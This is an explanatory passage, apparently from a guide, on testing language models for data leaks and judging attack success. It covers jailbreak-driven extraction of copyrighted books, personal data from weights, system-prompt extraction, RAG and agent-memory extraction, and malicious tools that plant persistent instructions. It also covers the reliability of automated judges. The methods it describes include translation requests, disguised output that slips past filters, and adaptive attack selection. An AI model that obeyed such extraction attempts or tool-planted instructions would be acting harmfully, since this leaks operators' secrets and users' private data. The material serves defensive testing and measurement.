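Suppose a story contains the sentence "The gardener wiped the lamp and set it back on the sill", and the model writes "cleaned" instead of "wiped". The first step finds a block of two matching words before the changed verb and a block of nine after it. The second step merges them into one block and counts 11 matched words, leaving out the changed one.

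Now suppose the whole story has 500 words and the output matches it in five places:

| Block | Position in the story | Matched words | Unmatched words since the previous block (story / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–90 | 90 | none |
| B | 92–150 | 59 | 1 / 1 |
| C | 157–206 | 50 | 6 / 5 |
| D | 400–459 | 60 | 193 / 240 |
| E | 480–484 | 5 | 20 / 31 |

The first merge joins A and B into a block of 149 words, and the first filter drops E. The second merge adds C, bringing the block to 199 words. D is too far away to merge and too short to keep on its own, so near-verbatim recall is 199/500, or 39.8%.

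With D included, it would be 51.8%. At 60 words, D is well above the usual 37-word standard, so many researchers would accept it as extracted text. Ahmed and colleagues chose to miss some genuine extraction rather than risk counting coincidences. For the same reason, passages in the wrong order may not count, and a passage the model repeats counts only once.

### Results for the thirteen books

These are the results for the first Harry Potter book. The cost covers the continuation phase only:

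| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

This book was an exception, as most of the runs recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books: this one, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The probe failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books, as it did for the new novel.

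A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* to about 3,700. GPT-4.1's figure depends heavily on the procedure. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. This procedure gave the model more of the book's text, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

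The table isn't a ranking of the models either, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model to get as much text as possible and mostly reported the best single run. They don't claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorises more than the others.

The cost matters in a copyright dispute because few people would pay $120 for an imperfect copy of a book they could buy for much less. It would matter less to someone looking for text that isn't on sale, such as private correspondence. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result also shows that extraction can be cheap.

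The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer in Claude's user interface by November 29, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on December 9. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these percentages don't describe current services.

### Ruling out text the model could have guessed

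The new novel in that study was a negative control. No model could have memorised it, so any apparent extraction would have been an error. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that every extraction claim needs such a control, using unseen text as similar as possible to the text being tested.

One study took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only unseen passage that the model reproduced had a copy in the training data.

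A dispute over fine-tuning concerns both match length and controls. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 made them reproduce large parts of books that were not among the fine-tuning examples. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model a detailed summary of each passage, collected 100 replies and counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. By this measure, coverage of Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl* rose from 6.2% to about 35% on all three models, and coverage of some books reached 85–90%.

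Cooper rejects the coverage figures. A five-word match is too short to rule out coincidence, and the summaries give the model names, events and some of the original wording. A filter removed five-word runs copied from the summary, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, but no single reply matched its own passage for more than 20 words in a row. The researchers also didn't run the procedure on books published after the models' training.

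Cooper does accept the longer matches, up to about 460 words, as genuine extraction, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a lot of memorised text. Cooper has worked on competing measures of memorisation, but anyone could check the main objection by repeating the test on new books. Until someone does, the long matches are good evidence of memorisation but the coverage percentages are not. None of these 2026 studies tested a commercial model released after 2025, so they don't show how much newer services would reveal.

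### What a developer can test

A developer can look up suspected leaks in the training data. They can also run the standard test on the model before chat training, when memorised text is easier to find, and can focus on passages that occur many times in the training data, because models reproduce these more readily.

Developers can also measure token probabilities instead of waiting for a passage to appear. As it writes, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage *y* after a prompt *p* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

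*P*(*y* | *p*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *p*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*₅₀ | *p*, *y*₁…*y*₄₉)

If a model assigns a probability of 90% to each token in a memorised 50-token passage, it has about a 0.5% chance of producing the whole passage in one reply. A tester who samples one reply will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who samples 600 has about a 95% chance of getting it.

Cooper and colleagues used this method to test the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B for memorisation of *The Da Vinci Code*. They set the probability threshold for evidence of memorisation by scoring a later book by the same author, removing quotations from older works and taking the highest remaining score. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above the threshold, but only 12.3% of the book lay in passages that an attacker could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage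 right at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. A developer should report both percentages, because the first measures how much of the book the model has memorised and the second how much an attacker could realistically extract.

Matching books in this way is never perfect, since an author's new book differs from the old one in many respects. Planted markers avoid this problem. Before training, the developer generates a large set of random strings, often called canaries, and randomly selects some to put into the training data. Because the selection is random, the unused strings make an ideal comparison.

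Suppose the bookshop fine-tunes a model on old customer emails. It adds an email from an invented customer with a random order number, and keeps back 999 other numbers generated in the same way. After training, it measures the probability of each number at that point in the email. The formula that Cooper and colleagues use for their comparisons also works here:

*p*-value = (1 + number of unused strings that score at least as high) / (number of unused strings + 1)

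If the planted number scores above all 999 others, the *p*-value is 1/1,000, which is strong evidence of memorisation. If 300 others score at least as high, it is about 0.3, and the shop has no evidence that the model stored the number. A shop that plants many markers should require a lower *p*-value for each, because about one in twenty unmemorised markers will fall below 0.05 by chance.

The developer can plant one marker once, another ten times and another a hundred times to see how repetition affects memorisation. However, the results apply only to similar text, and the developer has to plant the markers before training ends.

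### Personal data in the weights

Personal details are usually much shorter than 50 tokens, so a tester can't rely on length to rule out coincidence. A model is very unlikely to guess a random ten-digit phone number, but it could easily guess an email address that combines someone's name with their employer's domain. The tester has to check the details against the training data or a good substitute.

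*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes text that only looks like personal data from details verified in the training data. In one experiment, GPT-J-6B (also called GPT-Neo 6B) received 5,000 prompts that contained no personal details. On average over three runs, its replies included 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, company correspondence in its training data. In the ChatGPT study, Nasr and colleagues found that 16.9% of 15,000 outputs from their attack contained personal details that also appeared in their nine terabytes of web text. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% did. By contrast, most of the social security numbers in the 2022 DeepMind test were invented, so testers can't assume that a convincing detail is either genuine or invented.

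*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) describes two ways to extract a particular person's details from a model. A memorisation attack gives the model the text that came before the detail in the training data. An association attack names the person in wording that was not in the training data. Memorisation attacks recover more but require the original documents, while association attacks are closer to what a stranger could do with only a name. If the bookshop's model produces an invented customer's address only under the memorisation attack, the address is in the weights, but a stranger may have trouble extracting it.

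Language models can memorise personal data during fine-tuning even when the finished service has no reason to produce it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies this in models trained for tasks such as classifying health records, where patients' details appear in the input but never in the correct answer. The main test prompts the model with the original text that precedes each detail. The paper treats the resulting extraction rate as an approximate lower bound because more elaborate prompts may recover more.

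Fine-tuning can also expose details from a model's earlier training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which access to a fine-tuning API increased the leakage of personal data that the model had already memorised. A business that fine-tunes a rented model therefore has to protect both its own customers and strangers in the provider's training data. It can search its customers' records when it checks a leak, but it usually has no way to identify the strangers.

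## Testing for leaks of system prompts and private context

A service can also leak text from its system prompt, a retrieved document or an agent's memory of earlier conversations, none of which was in the model's training data. Operators can read this text, so they know what must not appear in a reply and don't have to search training data for a match. They can also change the text before the test to make leaks easier to spot.

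### Planting markers and sending probes

The usual change is to add a marker, a random string like the canaries that developers plant in training data. The bookshop could test its assistant like this:

1. Put a different marker in each place that holds private text, such as the system prompt, each confidential document and each invented customer's stored memory. A match then identifies the source of the leak.
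2. Have the attacker model send single requests in new conversations, and then hold longer conversations that approach the private text gradually.
3. Save everything the system sends out, including what it passes to its tools.
4. Search the saved output for exact copies of the markers, and then for near copies.
5. Have a judge check whether the output gives away the meaning of the private text in other words.
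6. Repeat each probe, say ten times, because a leak may happen only occasionally.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, ran a simpler version on 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Each system prompt contained a random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, wrote the attacks. Only an exact copy of the string counted as a leak. Every model had the same string, so the software blanked it out of the replies before the agent saw them. Otherwise, the agent could have carried the string from one conversation into another.

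The agent obtained the string from 296 models, or 82%. It failed on 50, and the other 17 were unsuitable, for example because they produced only audio. Four models released later brought the successes to 300. At least 272 of these took a single message, though most attempts were single messages anyway. Requests to translate or simplify the instructions accounted for the most successes. Testing of each model ended after its first leak, so the methods that the agent tried early were used on all the easy models, and the methods can't be ranked by their success counts.

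Many of the newest models withstood the attacks, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, although Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 leaked. About 2,700 further conversations with the hardest models produced only one more successful attack. This is good evidence that those models resist these methods. It is weaker evidence of how well they protect real secrets, because a model may guard a meaningless string less carefully than something labelled as patient records. Operators can test this by also planting realistic but invented records.

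An attacker with many methods needs a way to choose among them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, gave their agent 14 single-message methods, 14 multi-turn ones and 20 attempts per model. Before each attempt, the agent picks the method with the highest value of

success rate + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of attempts so far and *n* the number that used this method. After ten attempts, a method with two successes in four tries scores 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, and one that failed on its only try scores 2.15. The agent therefore gives the neglected method another chance. Closed commercial models took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 1.3 for models that hobbyists had fine-tuned, so a test limited to single messages would be weakest on the better-defended models.

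### What exact matching misses

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools that detect leaks by placing a marker before the system prompt and looking for it in replies. The default checks missed the leaks because the model repeated its instructions without the marker. Placing several markers inside the prompt, next to the most sensitive parts, is safer.

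A model may also copy a marker imperfectly. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, has a two-step check for a marker that would show whether its questions had leaked. The check first looks for an exact copy, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then slides a window of the marker's length along the output and calculates

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one string into the other) / (length of the longer string)

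An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, so a 16-character marker with one wrong character scores 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. Serpa and colleagues used an exact-match rule without this scoring as a second step, so they did not count a partial leak from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

Neither step detects a paraphrase. Suppose the bookshop's system prompt contains the confidential rule "Signed copies may be discounted by at most 15 percent", followed by a marker. A customer gets the assistant to say, "The most we can take off an autographed book is 15 percent." This reply reveals the rule, but it doesn't contain the marker and shares no more than two consecutive words with the rule.

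Measures of word overlap fail here too. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023), an early systematic study, counted a prompt as approximately extracted if at least 90% of its tokens appeared in the attacker's guess in the same order. The assistant's reply contains only three of the rule's ten words in order, or 30%. The approximate measure is still much better than requiring an exact copy of every sentence. On GPT-3.5, 87.5% of the prompts counted as extracted under the approximate measure, compared with 46.7% under the exact one.

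To find paraphrases, the tester needs a judge that compares meanings. The tester can list the confidential facts and ask the judge which of them a reader could learn from the reply. A single overall similarity score is less useful, because a harmless reply about signed copies would also resemble the rule. The judge should see the whole conversation. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that an attacker may piece the text together from several replies. If one reply puts the limit above a tenth and another puts it below a fifth, the attacker has learned a range that neither reply gives alone.

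Some markers can still be recognised after rewording. *ContextLeak* (2025) audits ways of keeping the examples in a prompt private. Its markers include random strings, rare words and false statements, and a judge can recognise the false statements in any wording. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses markers based on meaning for the same reason, to trace AI agents to their owners. The bookshop could set its discount limit to 13 percent for one test and 17 percent for the next. If the limit in the assistant's answers changed to match, the shop could be almost certain that it came from the prompt.

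Attackers can also have the model disguise its output. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. The filter completely stopped their ordinary attack on three models. They then told Llama 2 70B to change its output in a way they could reverse, and recovered between 68% and 80% of the prompts, depending on where the prompts came from. A search for markers would miss such leaks unless the tester reversed the common disguises first.

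### Leaks from real applications

For *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. They sent each one a set of attacks from open-source security communities and repeated every attack ten times.

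Overall, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their system prompts, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81.0% to 93.5%. The researchers anonymised the platforms' results, so readers can't tell which did best. Serpa and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 study, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs on OpenAI's platform were vulnerable.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions in their prompts against disclosure. This shows that such instructions often fail, but not how much they help, because the figure excludes applications that didn't leak. A controlled experiment by Zheng and colleagues on four models gives a better estimate. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, and a description of known attacks reduced it by 18.4%.

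The leaked prompts contained the following:

| Information | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| The application's tasks and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as the names and inputs of tools | 5.1% |
| Content from private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| API keys and other access secrets | 1.6% |
| Sensitive internal instructions, such as rules for resisting jailbreaks | 0.8% |

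The 1.6% comes to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to a mapping service. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the key at the developer's expense.

### Confirming a prompt without the original

A language model asked for its system prompt can invent a convincing one, so Yang and colleagues asked developers for confirmation when they could find contact details. Otherwise, they required consistent text in at least seven of ten repeats of the same attack, and two researchers had to agree after reading the logs. Repetition rules out a one-off invention, but a model may invent the same text every time it is asked the same question, so agreement between different questions is better evidence.

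Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito sent up to 105 differently worded requests to extract each prompt. They then trained a small model to estimate how much of the real prompt each answer contained, based on how well the answers agreed, and checked the estimates against the original prompts. When the small model was at least 90% confident in an answer, it was right more than 90% of the time for most of the models they attacked.

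They also tried the approach on commercial services, asking for the prompt in several languages and translating the answers back into English. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could compare the result with a version of the prompt that was already public. The extracted text was very similar but lacked three of the published sentences and had an extra one. Extractions in different languages showed the same differences, so the researchers suggested that Anthropic had updated the prompt since its publication. Someone who checked the extraction only against the published version might have mistaken a correct result for a partly invented one.

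More recent claims of success call for caution. Zheng and colleagues report extracting the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they attacked. They counted an extraction as successful if its consistency score reached 0.7. This score averages the similarity of the answers when the agent repeated a method and when it switched methods. In one case, they could compare the extracted prompt with one recovered from the program code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the similarity was 0.94.

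That is good evidence for one prompt, but it doesn't validate the others. The agent reached the 41 models through an API, where there may be no system prompt unless the caller supplies one. A model without one could describe its trained habits consistently, and the description would count as an extracted prompt. Also, 26.8% of the models named the wrong developer, so even a consistent answer can contain false information. Outsiders should call such text a probable prompt until the operator confirms it or the original turns up elsewhere.

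### Documents that a search tool fetches

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that best match the user's message to the model's context. One reply can reveal only a few passages, so testers need to measure how many passages an attacker can collect over many queries.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, compared six attacks across 14 models and four document collections, allowing 200 queries per attack. Each query combined a topic, which steered the search, with an instruction to repeat the passages it fetched. They found that

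share leaked ≈ coverage × trigger rate

Coverage is the number of different passages the search fetched, divided by the most that 200 queries could have fetched. The trigger rate is the share of queries that made the model repeat fetched text. In one attack on Gemini 3 Flash with a collection of company emails, coverage was 87.4% and the trigger rate was 88.5%. Their product is 77%, close to the measured 72.3%.

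Testers should report both coverage and the trigger rate. If coverage is high but the trigger rate is low, the passages are protected only because the model usually doesn't repeat them, and a better-worded instruction could change that. The most successful attack overall leaked 88.3% of the possible maximum from Gemini 3 Flash but only 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3 with the same emails. Another attack leaked 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3, so a tester who used only the most successful attack overall would have badly underestimated how much that model could leak.

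The 88.3% is a share of the maximum number of passages the queries could fetch, not of the whole collection. If each query fetched four passages, 200 queries could fetch at most 800, and 88.3% of that would be about 706, or 1.4% of a collection of 50,000. An attacker with more queries could take more, though some passages might be hard to reach.

Changes to the system can affect leaks even when the documents stay the same. A component that rewrites users' queries to improve the search also improved the attackers' coverage. A component that summarised passages before they reached the model reduced leaks, but made the answers less faithful to the documents. Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more, so an operator should repeat the test after upgrading the model.

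*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) counts a near copy as a leak if it is within a set distance of the original, because counting only exact copies would understate the loss of privacy. If the bookshop's assistant can look up orders, the shop also has to check that customers see only their own. It can create two test accounts with different markers, log in as one and search the replies for the other's marker.

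### What an agent remembers

An agent's memory may hold details from many conversations, sometimes with different users. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) studied agents that store users' requests with the agent's solutions and reuse them as examples for later tasks. Its attack, MEXTRA, extracted other users' stored requests using only ordinary access to the agent. Some agents end with an action instead of a written reply, so attacks designed for retrieval systems may not work on them. A tester therefore has to check both actions and replies for private text.

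Giving each user a separate memory prevents the agent from drawing on one customer's records when it serves another, but private data can still leak. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) demonstrates an attack through a malicious tool. Agents often include remembered details in the information they send to a tool, so whoever controls the tool can collect them. The tool's responses can also plant instructions in the agent's memory that restart the attack in later sessions, without any further action by the user.

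To test for this, the operator can connect a tool that records what it receives, put a marker in an invented user's memory, and give the agent tasks that don't require the marker. If the marker reaches the tool, the agent has leaked it, even if every reply looks harmless. The test should continue into a new session to check whether any instructions planted by the tool persist.

### How serious is a leaked prompt?

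OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, lists system prompt leakage among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It also advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito likewise concluded that "prompts are not secrets". Serpa and colleagues agree, and recommend leaving anything out of the prompt that would cause trouble if users saw it.

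Other researchers regard the prompt as property worth protecting. Yang and colleagues call it a critical form of intellectual property, and Nayan and colleagues treat its confidential parts as a protected asset. The companies behind the six platforms all acknowledged the reports of the June 2026 findings, but only Alibaba and Baidu assigned a severity level, and both chose medium. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues don't fit well in a bug bounty programme because they aren't separate bugs that a developer can fix directly.

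The two sides agree about passwords and keys, which the application can store elsewhere and use without showing them to the model. They disagree about the instructions, which have to reach the model, usually through the prompt. Every application that leaked anything leaked its instructions, and someone who has them can copy much of a product built on a model that anyone can rent. But published attacks work on more than 80% of applications, so a business that depends on keeping its prompt secret already has little protection.

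A leaked prompt can also help with further attacks. Yang and colleagues describe a flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, that let attackers use details from its prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. The leak made the weakness easier to exploit, but the tool would have needed better protection even if the prompt had stayed secret.

Testers can therefore grade a leak by what someone could do with the leaked text. A working key is serious even if the attack succeeds only once in a thousand tries, whereas an instruction to be polite hardly matters. The bookshop's discount limit falls in between, since customers who know it will ask for the full 15 percent. The endings of the novels matter more to the shop, but it doesn't need to put them in the prompt, because the assistant can recommend *The Lamp at Harrow Point* without knowing how it ends.

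## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A program can confirm many leaks by searching for a planted marker or calculating near-verbatim recall. Harmful output usually has no original to match, so a judge has to read the reply and decide whether it provides what the attacker wanted. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) scored the replies to one attack with three language models, giving each the same instructions, and the attack success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. All three judges were small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ less.

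### Four kinds of judge

A **keyword match** searches a reply for a refusal phrase such as "I can't help" and counts any reply without one as a success. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it can count a refusal in unusual wording as a success. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a model asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent instead warns parents about the danger, and the match records a jailbreak. It can also miss a successful attack. If the bookshop's assistant wrote, "I'm sorry, I can't reveal the ending, but I'd keep an eye on the gardener," the match would record a refusal even though the reply hints at the ending.

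A **trained classifier**, such as HarmBench's or Llama Guard, has learned from replies that people labelled as harmful or harmless. It is fast and repeatable, but less reliable on replies that differ from its training examples. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers to multi-turn attacks as unsafe. A GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with human raters overall.

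A **language model with a rubric** (a written scoring guide) reads the request and the reply and assigns a score. Testers can change the criteria without training a new model. A common error is to mistake an on-topic reply for an answer to the request. Davis and colleagues describe a request for ways to mine cryptocurrency on other people's hacked devices. The target model replied with advice for victims of a hacked wallet, and the scoring model recorded a success.

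The style of a reply also affects the verdicts of model-based judges. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of harmful replies could increase the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When replies were altered specifically to fool the judges, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe.

**People** are slow and expensive, but testers use their labels to check the other three kinds of judge. People also disagree with each other, especially when nobody has told them exactly what counts as a success.

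### What counts as a success

Sometimes a model appears to comply but provides nothing useful, such as headings with placeholders under them. A judge that looks for a cooperative tone will count this as a success. False content is harder to classify. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large check of judges against human labels, the labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. Other tests require details that someone could use, so they would count the broken code as a failure. The first rule measures whether the attack overcame the model's refusal training, while the second is closer to measuring what an attacker gains.

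Studies differ in which partial answers they count as successes. Three studies from 2026 score replies from 1 to 5, but *RedDarwin* (2026) counts only a 5 as a success, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, counts a 4 or 5, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts anything from 3 up. If 15 of 100 replies score 5, ten score 4, 15 score 3 and the rest score lower, the success rate is 15%, 25% or 40%, depending on the cut-off. The three scales also word their levels differently, so the same reply might score differently on each.

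A judge that reads only the latest reply will miss harm that builds up over a conversation, as when the bookshop's assistant clears the suspects one by one. Owiredu-Ashley's judges had this limitation because they were given the attacker's objective and the current reply but not the earlier ones.

### What agreement figures mean

Later work commonly cites two figures as evidence that automated judges are reliable. HarmBench's classifier agreed with human raters 93.2% of the time, and X-Teaming's judge agreed with that classifier 84.5% of the time. The second figure measures agreement between two automated judges, either or both of which may be wrong about a given reply, so it does not establish the accuracy of X-Teaming's judge. If both figures applied to the same replies, X-Teaming's judge could agree with human raters on anywhere from 77.7% to 91.3% of them.

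People also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In the judge check for *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed with each other on 76.0% of 288 replies and with the automated judge on 82.3% and 81.2%. Half the sample was harmful and half harmless, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about 50% of the time. Human labels with only 76% agreement are a weak standard for any judge, though the paper presents these results as support for the one it used.

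Annotators may agree more often when they are asked a more specific question. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two annotators judged whether conversations violated a policy, with a kappa of 0.73. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators judged whether each reply completely answered the original question, with a kappa of 0.86. The replies and the annotators also differed, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

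Agreement between people and automated judges also depends heavily on which replies the researchers choose. In *RedDarwin*, two people each checked 100 replies and agreed with the judge on 95% and 96% of them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated grader judged each reply five times. One person then labelled 618 replies, mostly harder cases in which the grader's five judgments differed or the grader abstained. On the 341 replies with split judgments, the person and the grader agreed 56% of the time, no better than chance. On a random sample of 80 unanimous judgments, they agreed 79% of the time.

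In that sample, the grader counted 402 successful attacks and the person counted 494. The grader missed 31% of the successes that the person found, and the person judged 15% of the replies it flagged to be harmless. Judges can therefore make a target look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* looked only at replies that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of them, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and a version of Llama Guard. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. (The paper's count of harmful replies, 1,437, doesn't match its percentage, 78%, but the spread of scores suggests that the count is right and most of the flagged replies were harmless.)

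The selection removed the obvious refusals, so this doesn't mean the judges are near chance on ordinary test results. But a reported success rate counts only the flagged replies. A judge can have high overall agreement with people because it classifies plain refusals correctly, and still be unreliable on the replies that determine that rate.

### When false alarms outnumber real failures

Suppose a test produces 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain real failures. The judge catches 95% of the real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts:

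| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No failure | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 68 of the 1,000 transcripts as successful attacks, or 6.8%, when the true rate is 2%. Of those 68, 49 are false alarms. A paper could truthfully describe this judge as 95% accurate, because it classifies 950 transcripts correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

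Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

reported rate = *t* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. When *a* is small, nearly all replies are harmless, so even a small *f* produces many false alarms.

Rearranging the formula corrects a reported rate:

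*a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 2%. When failures are rare, a small error in *f* changes the corrected rate a lot. An estimate of 4% for *f* would give a corrected rate of 3.1%, and an estimate of 6% would give 0.9%. An estimate of 5% from 200 hand-labelled harmless replies has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which is larger than the true success rate.

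*ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge wrongly flags about 12% of harmless conversations and misses about 15% of violations, and that the resulting error in the success rate is about 2.5 percentage points. The error is that small, by the formula above, only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%, where false flags and missed violations roughly cancel out. On a well-defended target with a true rate of 2%, the success rate measured with the same judge would be 13.5%.

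When failures are rare, it is therefore better to have a person read every flagged transcript, which in the example means 68 transcripts instead of 1,000. The tester also needs to read some of the transcripts that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal failures the judge missed. Replies that get different verdicts when the same judge scores them several times are a good place to start.

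### Several judges

If three judges make their mistakes independently, a majority vote removes most of the false alarms. Applied to the 1,000 transcripts, with each judge as accurate as the one above, the expected results are:

| Rule for a success | Real failures found | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 19 | 49 | 6.8% |
| At least two of three flag it | 20 | 7 | 2.7% |
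| All three flag it | 17 | 0 | 1.7% |

Real judges are unlikely to be this independent, because language models are trained on similar text and the same misleading reply can cause several of them to misjudge it. If all three made the same mistakes, the vote would be no more accurate than a single judge.

There is little evidence that voting improves accuracy. Owiredu-Ashley used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as judges and took the median of their scores. These models were also the targets, so each judged some of its own replies. All three judges agreed on each of the four successful attacks, and most of their disagreements were about whether to score a refusal 1 or 2, which couldn't affect the outcome. Owiredu-Ashley reports that individual judges would have made errors in several other rounds, but the study had no human labels to show which judge was right.

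A panel's votes can also feed into a risk score. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) have three models classify each reply as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure. A reply counts as a harmful disclosure if at least two models classify it as one. The score weights these disclosures by severity, reduces the penalty if the reply includes a legal or ethical disclaimer, subtracts points when the judges disagree, and gives credit for safe alternatives. With equal weights for credit and penalty, one safe alternative can cancel out one severe disclosure, so a report that uses this score should also give the number of severe disclosures.

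### Checklists

A checklist replaces a general impression of harm with specific requirements. For a full success, *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, July 2026) requires the harmful answer to be complete and structured, to contain real values instead of placeholders, and to include steps or quantities that someone could follow to cause harm. Meeting any one of these requirements is enough for a lesser kind of success.

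They attacked six models with seven requests each and repeated the whole test three times. The lenient success rate ranged from 97.6% to 100%, while the strict rate, which counts only full successes, ranged from 66.7% to 78.6%. In one run, a third of the attacks succeeded only under the lenient rule, a difference that the lenient rate alone would not show.

The checklist makes the criterion clear, but the judging is less convincing. Three models from different families take the roles of grader, critic and defender, debate each reply for two rounds and then vote on each checklist item. In a check against human labels on 34 replies, the panel missed one of the 20 harmful replies and wrongly flagged five of the 14 harmless ones. Shen and colleagues call this a sanity check, not a proper validation. The same panel also guided the attacker, so some attacks may have succeeded by exploiting the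 panel's mistakes.

Davis and colleagues take a different approach, in which the judge never directly decides whether the reply is harmful:

1. A language model reads only the reply and writes the request that its content would answer. It leaves out anything that the reply merely repeats or refuses to provide. If nothing is left, the attack has failed.
2. The model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
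3. For each decoy, the model decides whether the reconstructed request or the decoy asks for the same thing as the original. It can also choose neither, which counts against the attack.
4. The attack succeeds if the reconstructed request wins at least three of the five comparisons.

For the attack whose measured success rate had varied by 82 percentage points between judges, this procedure reduced the difference to 12. It rarely mistook a refusal for a success, but it missed some real successes because the reply contained too little information to reconstruct the request. It could also miss leaks that depend on inference. When the bookshop's assistant listed the four suspects who could return in a sequel, its reply revealed the culprit. The reconstructed request would probably be about the sequel, so the procedure would record a failed attack.

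### Scores for each turn

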